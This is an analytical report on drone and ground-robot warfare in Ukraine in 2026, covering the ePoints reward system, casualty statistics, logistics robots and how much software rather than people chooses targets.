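The attack above needed five people: the reconnaissance pilot, the commander, the munitions preparer, the technician and the FPV pilot. In a small crew one person may do two of these jobs, but many more people in the unit support each crew. The best published breakdown is for Rubicon, an elite Russian drone organisation. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), a standard Rubicon detachment has 474 personnel on paper. Its FPV teams have three or four members each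 and total 160 people, about a third of the detachment. The others include reconnaissance teams, a battle command group of 14, signallers, mechanics and an ordnance group.

Any of the five could stop the attack on those two soldiers by refusing to do his part. But a detachment has 30 quadcopter FPV teams, so a commander whose pilot refuses can call another team, much as China's leaders found other generals in 1989.

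### How Ukraine counts its hits

Ukrainian units upload video of their strikes to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield information system. Staff at Brave1, a government agency for defence technology, check the footage, and the unit receives "ePoints" according to what it hit. Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market* describes an online catalogue of drones and electronic warfare equipment where units have been able to spend the points since August 2025. The state pays the manufacturer. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* reports that roughly 95% of drone units were using the system and that their orders in 2026 had reached 14 billion hryvnia, on top of ordinary supplies.

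Officials use the points to steer what crews attack. UNITED24 Media published an early list that gave 6 points for killing a soldier and 20 for damaging a tank. Brave1's director later quoted 12 points for a casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one, according to the defence publisher Janes. The reward for stopping a tank has thus fallen from more than that for three soldiers to less than that for two, which gives crews that want new drones more reason to target soldiers.

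The rewards also encourage competition. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the scheme as a contest with prizes for high scorers and quotes Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk: "The more you destroy, the more you receive." The news site Censor.NET promotes a video beside *Exchange of e-points for drones* (2026) in which two pilots from the same unit race each other to attack Russian soldiers. Racing may make both pilots faster, but it can also send two drones after one target while another target escapes. Units are also likely to neglect work that earns no points. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence at first rewarded only confirmed drone strikes, then added reconnaissance and ground robots, and later sniper fire and low-level air defence.

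Rewards also affect reporting, because a unit that gets equipment for each confirmed hit will film more of its strikes and upload more of the footage. The President of Ukraine reported nearly 820,000 targets for 2025, and the count for 2026 passed two million in November. Some of that increase may come from better record-keeping.

Units also have a motive to claim doubtful hits, and the video check only partly limits this. If a video shows an explosion next to a man who then lies motionless, the verifier cannot tell whether he is dead, badly hurt or pretending. Press reports also confuse casualties with deaths. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces reported 20,002 Russian casualties for November, but UA.News reported them all as deaths in its headline, *Unmanned aerial systems killed more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November* (2026).

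The most important potential bias in the 70% share is an undercount of casualties from other weapons. Drones carry cameras and their crews earn points for the footage, but shells and mines often injure people whom nobody is filming. If the General Staff's total misses many of those casualties, the drones' share is too high. The share could also be too low, because the General Staff may include lightly wounded soldiers whom the drone count leaves out.

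### Russia's drone units

Russia's defence minister set up the drone unit Rubicon in August 2024, partly in response to Ukraine's own specialised drone units. It grew from about 1,450 people in spring 2025 to about 5,000 in spring 2026. Its crews mainly hunt Ukrainian drone teams and supply vehicles well behind the front line. They find the drone teams partly by detecting signals from their antennas. Rubicon destroyed 70% of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade, according to a Radio Free Europe report that Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite.

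Rubicon helped Russia retake the ground Ukraine had held around Sudzha, in Russia's Kursk region. Ukrainian brigades near Kostyantynivka also credited it with some Russian advances in 2025, because they could no longer supply their infantry and drone positions there. Rubicon did not produce a breakthrough, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) concludes that Russia's drone units in general narrowed the gap with Ukraine in 2025 without a decisive success. As it grew rapidly, Rubicon lowered its recruiting standards and took experienced crews from ordinary brigades, which probably left those brigades with weaker drone support.

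### Drones that attack drones

Both sides now also use interceptor drones, which ram other drones or explode beside them. Kostiuk and colleagues attribute their rise to two problems. Ukraine could not afford to fire expensive missiles at cheap drones, and jamming stopped working once drones were controlled through fibre-optic cables, so defenders went back to physically destroying them. Rubicon also has interceptors. In 2026 Ukraine's General Staff was counting thousands of Russian drones lost over a few days. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine* (2026) reports 1,559 for a single day in November, a figure that covers drones destroyed by any method, including guns.

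Interceptors complicate the statistics because a downed drone can count as a target hit, though nobody dies. The ministry's monthly figures, from UA.News' report on targets and its *Since the beginning of the year, the Defense Forces have struck 302,000* (2026), show how much the gap between targets hit and deaths has grown.

| Month in 2026 | Soldiers killed or wounded by drones | All targets hit by drones | Soldiers as a share of targets |
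|---|---|---|---|
| January | 29,572 | 105,800 | 28% |
| March | 33,989 | 157,200 | 22% |
| June | 27,072 | 200,220 | 14% |
| September | 32,739 | 255,930 | 13% |

The number of targets more than doubled between January and September, while the number of soldiers rose by about a tenth. Interceptors probably explain part of the difference but not most of it. Even if they had brought down all 1,559 Russian drones on that November day, that would be just over a quarter of the roughly 5,700 daily targets the ministry reported for the first half of the month. Crews must also be hitting many more vehicles, shelters and other objects, or recording more of those hits. Either way, the drones were killing people at a much lower rate than the headline total of two million targets suggests.

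### Presence and decisions

If drones cause about 70% of casualties, the presence share for this kind of killing is at least 70%. It is probably well above that, because artillery, mines and glide bombs also kill without an attacker nearby. Most of the killing was already remote in 2022, when artillery caused most Ukrainian losses from kilometres away. Drones have mostly replaced one way of killing from a distance with another that is more accurate and can follow a person into a building.

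Drone crews are also in danger. Russian forces have largely stopped using tanks in assaults because drones can reach them up to 20 kilometres from the front, and crews do much of their flying from inside that zone. Rubicon's record against Ukrainian crews shows how exposed a pilot can be even far from his target.

The 70% figure does not measure decision share. In the attack described above, people chose where to look, whom to strike and whether to strike again. Even if drones flown that way caused every casualty in the war, software would not have chosen any of the victims. Kostiuk and colleagues found that software in Ukraine mostly speeds up information processing, helps with navigation and tracks targets, while human operators keep control over lethal decisions.

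## How much frontline work have ground robots taken over in Ukraine?

The drones that do most of the killing in Ukraine also make it dangerous to carry food and ammunition to the front. Trucks take supplies to distribution points in the rear. From there, the loads go by pickup, then by motorcycle or all-terrain vehicle, and finally on soldiers' backs. Ground robots mostly work on the last part of this route. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) places them between the last point a crewed vehicle can reach at tolerable risk and the positions beyond it.

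A ground robot is an uncrewed vehicle on wheels or tracks, and an operator usually steers it using video from its cameras. It typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms, according to a Ministry of Defence statement relayed in *Более 66 300 миссий выполнили НРК с начала года* (2026). A robot commander cited in 24 Kanal's *Це був великий сюрприз для росіян* estimates that a soldier walking about 20 kilometres to a position can carry no more than 20 kilograms. The robot can also bring out a wounded soldier on its way back.

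### The ministry's count

Ukrainian units completed 31,398 logistics and evacuation missions with ground robots in October 2026, about 1,000 a day. Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) gives the ministry's figures up to that month.

| Month in 2026 | Missions | Increase on the month before |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | 6% |
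| March | 9,072 | 14% |
| April | 11,028 | 22% |
| May | 14,059 | 27% |
| June | 16,663 | 19% |
| July | 19,935 | 20% |
| August | 25,136 | 26% |
| September | 28,491 | 13% |
| October | 31,398 | 10% |

The monthly total of missions grew by a factor of 4.2 in nine months, doubling about every 4.4 months. Growth then slowed. Between August and October the total rose by a quarter, which is a doubling time of about 6.2 months. The monthly total increased by 5,201 missions in August but by only 2,907 in October. Two months are too few to tell whether this is a lasting change or an effect of autumn weather.

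Much of the growth came from more units taking part. Bidochko reports that the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. Dividing the ministry's mission counts by those numbers gives 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so the average unit ran no more missions than before, although units new to the robots probably ran fewer than experienced ones.

The series can't reliably be extended back into 2025. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) gives just over 2,900 missions for November 2025, which would mean the total more than doubled by January. But the November figure includes only 67 units using robots, and the ministry has since expanded the reporting of robot missions in DELTA. As with drone strikes, ePoints encourage units to report more of what they do. The ministry also changed its description of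 the January missions, from "combat and logistical" in spring to logistics and evacuation later in the year.

Figures from a single brigade give better evidence of early growth. The 3rd Assault Brigade reported that robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later, according to Bidochko. That is a doubling every 3.6 months. Because both figures come from the same brigade, the increase does not depend on how many other units had started to report.

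However, these figures don't show what share of supply runs robots make. Calculating that would also require counts of the runs made by soldiers on foot, crews in vehicles and heavy aerial drones, which the ministry's series doesn't include. Aerial drones alone could change the share a great deal, since Bidochko notes that they deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions.

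The series also leaves out failed missions. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) explains that units log each successful mission to earn points. A robot that hits a mine on the way out is not counted, so the total could rise even if a growing share of robots never arrived. The ministry does not publish a matching series for lost robots.

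The front is about 1,200 kilometres long, so October's missions averaged slightly less than one per kilometre per day.

### The shares that units report

Some units report that ground robots deliver a very high share of their supplies. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handle up to 90% of deliveries, according to Bidochko. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites a November 2025 BBC report that robots were bringing up to 90% of all supplies to front-line positions around Pokrovsk.

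The most widely quoted figure is that robots handled about 80% of frontline logistics for the Third Army Corps, which fights in the east around Lyman. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) attributes the figure to Andrii Kupriianov, a battalion commander in the corps, in an interview with the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske on 13 November. The article also mentions Reuters in its opening sentence, so readers could mistake the news agency for the source. Reuters' long report on the corps that week, carried by The Straits Times as *Operation Vivaldi*, does not contain the figure.

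The corps used the number before Kupriianov did. It announced in September that robots met "up to 80%" of its infantry's needs and carried out 90% of evacuation tasks at the front, according to Fakty's *Наземні роботи закривають до 80% потреб піхоти Третього корпусу на передовій* (2026). Both statements probably come from one estimate that the corps made about itself, and "up to 80%" may describe its best brigade or best week.

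The corps is far from typical. Its commander, Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, claims in *Biletskyi* (2026) that it has half of the Ukrainian army's ground robots. If he is right, all the other corps share the remaining half, and robots cannot be doing close to 80% of the supply work in most of them. The true share may be a little lower than he claims. Kohanets reports in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* that the corps carried out just over 18,000 robot missions in its first year, to June 2026. The ministry counted nearly 50,000 for the whole army in the first five months of 2026 alone.

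24 Kanal's *НРК заменят значительную часть солдат в логистике и бою* (2026), relaying a Guardian article, reported early in the year that ground robots provided 90% of the entire Ukrainian army's logistics. This can't be right if logistics means all supplies. At 300 kilograms a run, January's missions moved about 70 tonnes a day. Ukraine's artillery was firing at least 3,000 shells a day in August, and a standard 155-millimetre shell weighs more than 40 kilograms, so that many would weigh over 120 tonnes. The 90% may be true of the last few kilometres to some positions, which is what the BBC's figure described.

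Robots' share of evacuations depends heavily on which evacuations are counted. The corps's 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the dead. But in Glavcom's *Яку частку медичних евакуацій на фронті забезпечують роботи* (2026), Colonel Ihor Plis of the Medical Forces Command put robots' share of all medical evacuations at 0.25–0.3%. He said soldiers still bring out most of the wounded on foot or in armoured vehicles, cars, quad bikes and motorcycles.

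Both may be telling the truth. The corps said its robots evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers in a year. If those were all the robot evacuations in the country and made up 0.3% of the total, the army would have carried out about 200,000 evacuations. That total may well include the same soldier several times, on his way from the trench to a medical post and then a hospital. Robots normally cover only the most dangerous part of that journey, and a medical crew in an armoured vehicle then takes over. Still, Plis was speaking about the whole front, so his figure is better evidence than the brigade's of how most wounded soldiers get out.

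Commanders of robot units also describe the robots' work in terms of soldiers saved, and these figures should be read with similar care. The commander of NOVA, the 3rd Assault Brigade's logistics robot unit, told 24 Kanal that his robots carried over 240 tonnes to recaptured land during one operation. He reasonably divided that by 20 kilograms per soldier to get 12,000 trips on foot. But he then said the army would otherwise have needed 12,000 soldiers, which assumes each would have made only one trip.

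Nearly all the frontline work that ground robots do in Ukraine is transport. According to Bidochko, about 95% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and only 2% are combat. The brigade is a pioneer of armed robots, so combat is unlikely to make up a much larger share in most other brigades.

### Robots that fight

The robots' combat missions get far more attention than their supply runs, but most of the evidence for them comes from the units that carried them out. Khartiia, a Ukrainian National Guard formation, conducted what Bidochko calls Ukraine's first fully robotised operation in late 2024. The U.S. Army's training command studied the operation the following June and recommended pairing ground robots with aerial drones. This suggests that professional soldiers took the account seriously, but it does not confirm the result.

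The best-known defensive case dates from 2025, when a single robot with a heavy machine gun held a position for 45 days, according to Mykola Zinkevych, the officer whose unit ran it. "Only the UGV [uncrewed ground vehicle] system was present at the position," he said. Kirichenko, who quotes him, attributes the story to army officials and presents it as their claim. He adds that the robot was remote-controlled and needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. That comes to about 22 stops, so mechanics and ammunition carriers had to stay nearby. People also had to watch the video and decide when to fire.

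How hard Russian troops tried to take the position also matters. A machine gun can hold ground for weeks if nobody attacks it in strength. Zinkevych's claim covers how long the robot stayed there, but not how many assaults it beat off.

Zinkevych's unit also reports taking a position. In *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026), Zinkevych says robots captured Russian soldiers and liberated territory in a 2025 assault. Biletskyi says nobody had taken prisoners using only ground robots before. Prisoners are stronger evidence than an empty trench, because somebody had to surrender to the robots. But "only ground robots" describes just the assault. Operators steered the robots, and soldiers would have had to take charge of the prisoners eventually.

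The brigade then expanded the unit into NC13, which carries out only strike missions. NC13 claims more than 60 assault and special operations in nine months and another 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines. It also claims to have saved 6,000 lives, but Zinkevych told Tucha this is the number of people the robots replaced. For example, destroying a dugout might take up to eight soldiers, and NC13 would send two robots carrying explosives instead. Most of the soldiers they replaced would presumably have survived, so the robots cannot have saved 6,000 lives.

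The largest reported robot attack is also the hardest to confirm. In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels described an assault by 28 armed Ukrainian robots near Lyman. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* repeats their count of two robots with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two anti-tank launchers each, and eight that would drive up to a position and explode. According to the same channels, Russian forces repelled the attack.

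The detailed breakdown makes it plausible that a large group of robots attacked. But Russian sources had a reason to exaggerate the size of an attack they claim to have defeated, and Defense Express adds the caution "if the reported figures are accurate". The report is therefore much stronger evidence that Ukraine can send robots forward in large groups than that the robots can capture anything without infantry.

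### Soldiers still take the ground

Operation Vivaldi, the Third Army Corps' 2026 counteroffensive, is a better test because mapmakers working from public sources recorded where the front moved. The corps says it regained 277 square kilometres and 16 settlements. Reuters interviewed six participants but could not verify the commanders' accounts of the fighting.

According to NOVA's commander, robots went ahead to scout the routes and look for mines. Other robots then cleared those mines so that armoured vehicles and assault groups could pass. Armed robots attacked, and supply robots followed the assault groups into Russian-held territory with ammunition and food. At least once, a large bomber drone dropped explosive robots behind Russian lines.

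Infantry did the rest, and progress was slow. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas* (2026) describes the fight for Shandryholove, a village of 0.17 square kilometres. The first three soldiers barely got across the river in front of the village, and the next two groups turned back after setting off mines. Clearing the village took more than a month. The battalion commander said anti-personnel mines caused 80% of his casualties, which suggests the robots had removed only part of the danger.

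Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Reuters that Vivaldi took place in an area with fewer drones than some other parts of the front. Such attacks may therefore be harder elsewhere.

Soldiers are hard to replace in this role because occupying a village involves searching its cellars, telling civilians from enemies, guarding prisoners and staying to stop Russian troops from slipping back in. According to Kirichenko, infantry are also needed to find and drive out small groups of Russians who infiltrate towns. Although NOVA's commander has an interest in promoting his robots, he told 24 Kanal that if the army withdrew its infantry from the forward positions, everything else would collapse, including the robots and aerial drones.

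### What stops a ground robot

The most basic limit is the link to the operator. Many early robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, while supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the area that Russian drones watch. Robots travel at no more than 15 kilometres an hour, and often much slower, so a trip may require hours of unbroken control. Units switch between radio, fibre-optic cable, aerial relays and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. If the video fails, the robot may stop in a crater or on an open road, where a drone can destroy it.

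Bidochko reports that since mid-2026 Russia has fielded jammers aimed at the satellite frequencies that Ukraine's Starlink terminals use. The service can also change for reasons unrelated to the enemy. Many of the uncrewed systems in Vivaldi relied on Starshield, Starlink's military version, and in October 2026 Ukraine said that its use had been abruptly limited, although it was unclear who had ordered this. The people needed for robot logistics therefore include some at a foreign company, and a few of them could stop more supply runs than hundreds of operators could.

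Ground robots have to cross the craters, clay and ruins that aerial drones fly over. A robot section commander in an assault battalion told Uriadovyi Kurier that the machines are slow and easy to spot, break down, sink into Ukraine's black soil and often do not survive their first fight (*Командир відділення НРК «Лагідний»: «Це не про техніку, а про відповідальність»*).

Mines and FPV drones destroy many of the rest. A Khartiia commander said robots near Kupiansk, a town in the north-east, now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15 (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*). A robot maker's chief executive said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day. A lieutenant in the Third Army Corps said his unit was losing about three a day, which he called a small loss compared with the lives of infantrymen.

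October's missions would have used up about 2,100 robots if each lasted 15 missions, and about 7,800 if each lasted four. The ministry had signed contracts for just over 22,000 robots in roughly the first half of the year, or fewer than 4,000 a month. The army as a whole probably could not have sustained Kupiansk's loss rate for long, so losses there are likely to be worse than average.

Other units near Kupiansk report much better results. Orion, a National Guard unit, reported 85 missions in a month and a success rate of 99.57%, according to Fakti.bg's *Robots instead of soldiers*. That cannot be a percentage of 85 missions, because a single failure would lower the rate to 98.8%. It may refer to the weight of cargo delivered. A unit could also count a mission as successful if the robot delivered its load but was destroyed on the way back.

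Losing a robot is more serious during an evacuation because someone is waiting for it. Plis said that on one mission a unit lost five robots in a row. In another case, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days while Russian forces destroyed six robots sent for him. The seventh brought him out after a 64-kilometre journey. On most models the patient lies in the open, and some patients have had to shoot at drones themselves. The journey can also be too slow. A coordinator of a volunteer medical battalion told Glavcom that a soldier can lose his leg if he spends hours on a robot with a tourniquet high on his thigh, while medics in an armoured vehicle could loosen or move it.

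Because of these failures, units cannot rely on robots alone, even where robots do most of the carrying. A deputy commander of the 125th Brigade, where Kupriianov also serves, said in LB.ua's *Якщо є нагода поповнити запас на позиціях це треба робити* (2026) that weather or jamming can stop aerial drones and ground robots at the same time. He wants every position to keep an untouched reserve of supplies so that its soldiers can hold out until deliveries resume.

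Better software could ease the problem of the lost link. Bidochko writes that most robots described as autonomous follow a set path or steer around simple obstacles while an operator makes the important decisions, and that each additional drone generally still needs another operator. In November 2026 a Khartiia regiment claimed that one of its robots had driven almost 20 kilometres without an operator, according to UA.News' *Відео* (2026). Soldiers had first laser-scanned the route to build a 3D model of it. The regiment said the software would free operators to watch for mines and drone ambushes, which suggests that it still expects a person to supervise each run. On routes like this one, software would do much of the driving, but people would still choose the destination and the load.

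### Russia's smaller effort

Russia also uses ground robots for supply, evacuation and combat. Bidochko counts at least 32 documented Russian models, at least 20 of them with confirmed use in combat, but says that Russia runs far fewer missions than Ukraine.

The most detailed figures on Russian ground robots are Ukrainian counts of those hit. *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (Fraza, 2026) gives the Ministry of Defence's count of 4,073 Russian robots that drones destroyed or disabled between January and 23 November 2026. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) cites a lower tally from the Ukrainian General Staff, 3,213, even though it covers the whole period since the invasion began in 2022. The ministry may count robots that Russian crews later repaired, or count the same robot twice. Either total would mean that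 Russia has sent thousands of ground robots to the front.

Russia's robot fleet may not have grown as much as Ukraine's. Ukrainian drones hit 460 Russian robots in January and 498 in September, a rise of 8%, while the total number of targets Ukraine says its drones hit more than doubled. If Russia had quadrupled the number of robots it sent out, as Ukraine did, the drones would probably have found many more of them. This evidence is indirect, since Russian crews may have become better at hiding their robots or moved them to quieter routes.

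When Russian units lose the robots, they have to carry supplies with scarce armoured vehicles or with soldiers, according to the ministry's account in LB.ua's *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року* (2026).

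## How many attacks are made without a human deciding?

As far as public evidence shows, very few attacks are made without a human deciding. Software now steers many Ukrainian drones through the last stretch of an attack, and some of it can recognise a tank or a person, but in nearly every documented case a human picked the target. The clearest claim that drones attacked without a human picking the target concerns a single test of ten drones and comes from the man who supplied the technology.

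The word "autonomous" doesn't help much in sorting these cases, because Ukrainians apply it to any machine with basic autonomous functions, as Kostiuk and colleagues note. Claims about autonomous attacks fall into four kinds, which differ in who or what chooses the target.

| What the software does | Who chooses the target | Does it add to decision share? |
|---|---|---|
| Guides a drone to a target the pilot has marked | The pilot | No |
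| Recognises objects and suggests them as targets | The pilot, who may rely heavily on the suggestion | No |
| Searches a set area and attacks what it recognises | The software | Yes |
| Divides targets among several drones | Depends on the system | Only if nobody approved the targets |

### How terminal guidance works

FPV pilots often lose contact with a drone just before it hits. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Terminal guidance lets a computer on the drone take over before the pilot loses contact.

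The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test of Underdog, a small module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other firms' drones. The pilot flew an unarmed drone up to about 60 metres and moved a cursor over the image of a black car less than a mile away. He selected "pixel lock" and took his hands off the controls, and the drone dived almost to the windscreen before he took over again. The driver tried to shake off the drone for the next half-hour but failed.

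Software of this kind finds the marked object again in each frame of video and turns the drone towards it. The camera and the computer are both on board, so a jammer has no link to cut. But the test was easy, because it took place in daylight over open fields, with one slow car and no trees or power lines in the way.

The simplest systems follow a patch of contrast in the picture. They can lose the target when it drives into shadow, or start following something else. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. More advanced systems are trained to recognise types of object, which helps them keep tracking a truck as it passes behind a tree.

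The drone also has to reach the target area, and jamming can bring it down on the way. VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, has a cruise control for this. If the signal weakens, the pilot switches it on and the drone keeps its height, speed and direction until it is past the jamming. The pilot then looks for a target and locks on. If the link still works during the dive, the pilot can make small corrections, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest.

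The New York Times describes a combat mission in which Russian jammers stopped two ordinary drones that a pilot had sent against warehouses near the border. A second pilot, Lipa, then tried with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Lipa's navigator compared the camera image with a map and agreed that they had the right building, and Lipa flipped a switch to release the drone. It lost contact on the way down but still hit the wall, and nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone.

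Lipa and his navigator chose that building, so software made none of the targeting decisions. But the situation at the target can change before the drone arrives. Early Underdog modules could fly a drone the last 400 metres without the pilot, and by summer 2025 the limit was 2,000 metres. At 72 kilometres an hour, that increases the maximum flight time after lock-on from 20 seconds to 100. If the link fails in that time and a civilian walks up to the target, the pilot can't see the civilian or stop the drone.

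### Hit rates with and without guidance

Most published hit rates for terminal guidance come from people who make the technology or use it, and none comes from a controlled trial.

| Basis of the figure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS's interviews | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| A manufacturer's preliminary results from one brigade | 20% | 80% |
| Reported rate for Schmidt's drones | No comparison | Over 70% |

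The manufacturer is Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company, The Fourth Law, sells guidance modules for about $70 each. He gave his figures in The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. The rate for Schmidt's drones comes from DroneXL (2026), a drone news site summarising the New York Times investigation.

If these rates are right, guidance greatly reduces the number of drones used per hit. A crew that hits 15% of the time uses six or seven drones per hit on average, while one that hits 75% of the time uses fewer than two. CSIS similarly reports that one or two guided drones can do the work of eight or nine ordinary ones.

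However, the success rate without guidance depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Frontline interviewees told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. Comparing novices without the software to a good brigade with it would greatly overstate how much the software helps. A captain who integrates new technology in the Khartiia brigade, where Lipa serves, told the New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

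Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite an estimate that 43% of FPV missions end in a hit and 31% are lost to jamming, which allows a rough check. If guidance had saved every drone lost to jamming, and those drones had then hit as often as the others, the hit rate would have risen from 43% to 62%. If every saved drone had hit, it would have reached 74%. Overcoming jamming therefore can't by itself explain a jump from 20% to 80% unless jamming was much worse for that brigade. Some of the gain may come from helping weak pilots and hitting moving vehicles, and some from how people count. For example, if pilots lock on only after reaching a clear target, a tally of locked-on drones leaves out those that crashed on the way.

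A hit also doesn't necessarily disable the tank. Operators told CSIS that they expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably strike the tank but may miss its weak points.

### How many guided drones there are

Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. NORDA had supplied frontline units with more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of 2025. Auterion, a drone software company, announced in July 2025 that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year under a Pentagon contract. Each of these figures covers a single order or maker, and some are plans rather than deliveries, so adding them would not give a reliable total.

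They are still small next to the number of attacks. Ukraine recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). Even if units had used all 50,000 Underdog modules that year and hit with 75% of them, the modules would account for less than 5% of those hits. The New York Times also found that drones under full human control remained far more abundant and caused most battlefield wounds.

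Fibre-optic cable is a simpler alternative to guidance software. Vivdych (2026), *20% to 70%*, reports that cable-controlled drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to fly, but the pilot sees the target and steers until impact. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in 2024 and early 2025 both armies had trouble getting machine learning to work at the front and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. So while jamming pushes armies towards autonomy, it has also led the National Guard to use many more drones that a person controls all the way.

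### Software that recognises targets

Some drones can also identify targets. ZIR, a Ukrainian drone module, detects infantry, cars, trucks, artillery and tanks from a kilometre away and can lock on to them, according to CSIS. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, can identify up to 64 types of military target and transmit their coordinates so that other weapons can strike them, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. The performance figures for such systems come largely from companies and the people who work with them.

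Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a tank from a human but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or even a soldier from a civilian. She attributes this partly to the cheap analogue cameras that recorded most of Ukraine's drone footage. Letting such software choose targets would be dangerous wherever the two sides' troops are close together, which often happens when small groups infiltrate a town.

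Russian drone experts claim that the autopilot of the Tyuvik, a Russian attack drone, uses image recognition and maps loaded before the flight. Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that investigates weapons, independently examined downed Russian drones and found that Russia was adopting AI-enhanced ones.

### Search and attack within a set area

The American definition of an autonomous weapon includes a drone that searches an area and attacks what it finds without anyone approving the target. The least controversial examples attack fixed objects. X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, has trained software to search for a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it without a pilot. Whoever sends that drone to a particular depot has arguably already chosen the target, much as a crew does with a fire-and-forget missile.

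In June 2026 New Scientist reported that ten Ukrainian quadcopters had searched for people near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event. He said the drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they attacked whatever their software recognised. Glavnoe quotes him as saying that "everything that it finds in that particular area will be dead". He said the drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video.

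Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the test would, if confirmed, be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. Ukraine's government has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy, who was not there, says a military unit carried out the test. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, and the unit concluded that the ten quadcopters were responsible. But artillery or another drone crew could have hit the same men on an active front.

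The date is also odd. Kokhanovskyy placed the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 the Russians were attacking Chasiv Yar. He may have misremembered, but nobody has produced a record showing when the test took place.

Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal reports that he wants Ukraine to change its rules against fully autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a human only at the last step. Still, his account is technically plausible, since the attack he describes would need only a recognition module, an autopilot and permission to attack. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations but that mass deployment was still far off. Kokhanovskyy says Ukraine never used the technology more widely. Reports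 from 2023 also described Ukrainian drones striking without human help, but HuffPost Greece notes that those drones attacked vehicles and that nobody reported casualties.

The main claim about Russia's use of such weapons comes from Ukraine, its enemy. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had taken recovered drones apart and found a small computer with an Nvidia processor. This is good evidence that the V2U can process images on board, but it doesn't show how often, if ever, Russian crews let it select targets.

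### Libya in 2020

Before the Ukrainian test became public, writers usually cited the Kargu-2s in the UN panel's report on Libya as the first drones that might have killed on their own.

There is no proof either way on whether a Kargu-2 in Libya selected a human target. The panel's text says that both remotely piloted aircraft and autonomous weapons attacked the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating convoys, so readers can't tell which of them hit whom. Glavcom's article on the Ukrainian test says that nobody confirmed a death in the Libyan case. The missing data link also proves little, because a drone with terminal guidance needs no link once a person has pointed it at a truck.

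### Several drones sharing an attack

The best-documented system for controlling groups of drones in Ukraine is software from the company Swarmer. Kostiuk and colleagues say that a person sets the objectives and the software plans each drone's route and actions. They also say that Swarmer trained it on data from more than 82,000 combat missions. Ukrainian units usually fly three to eight drones with it.

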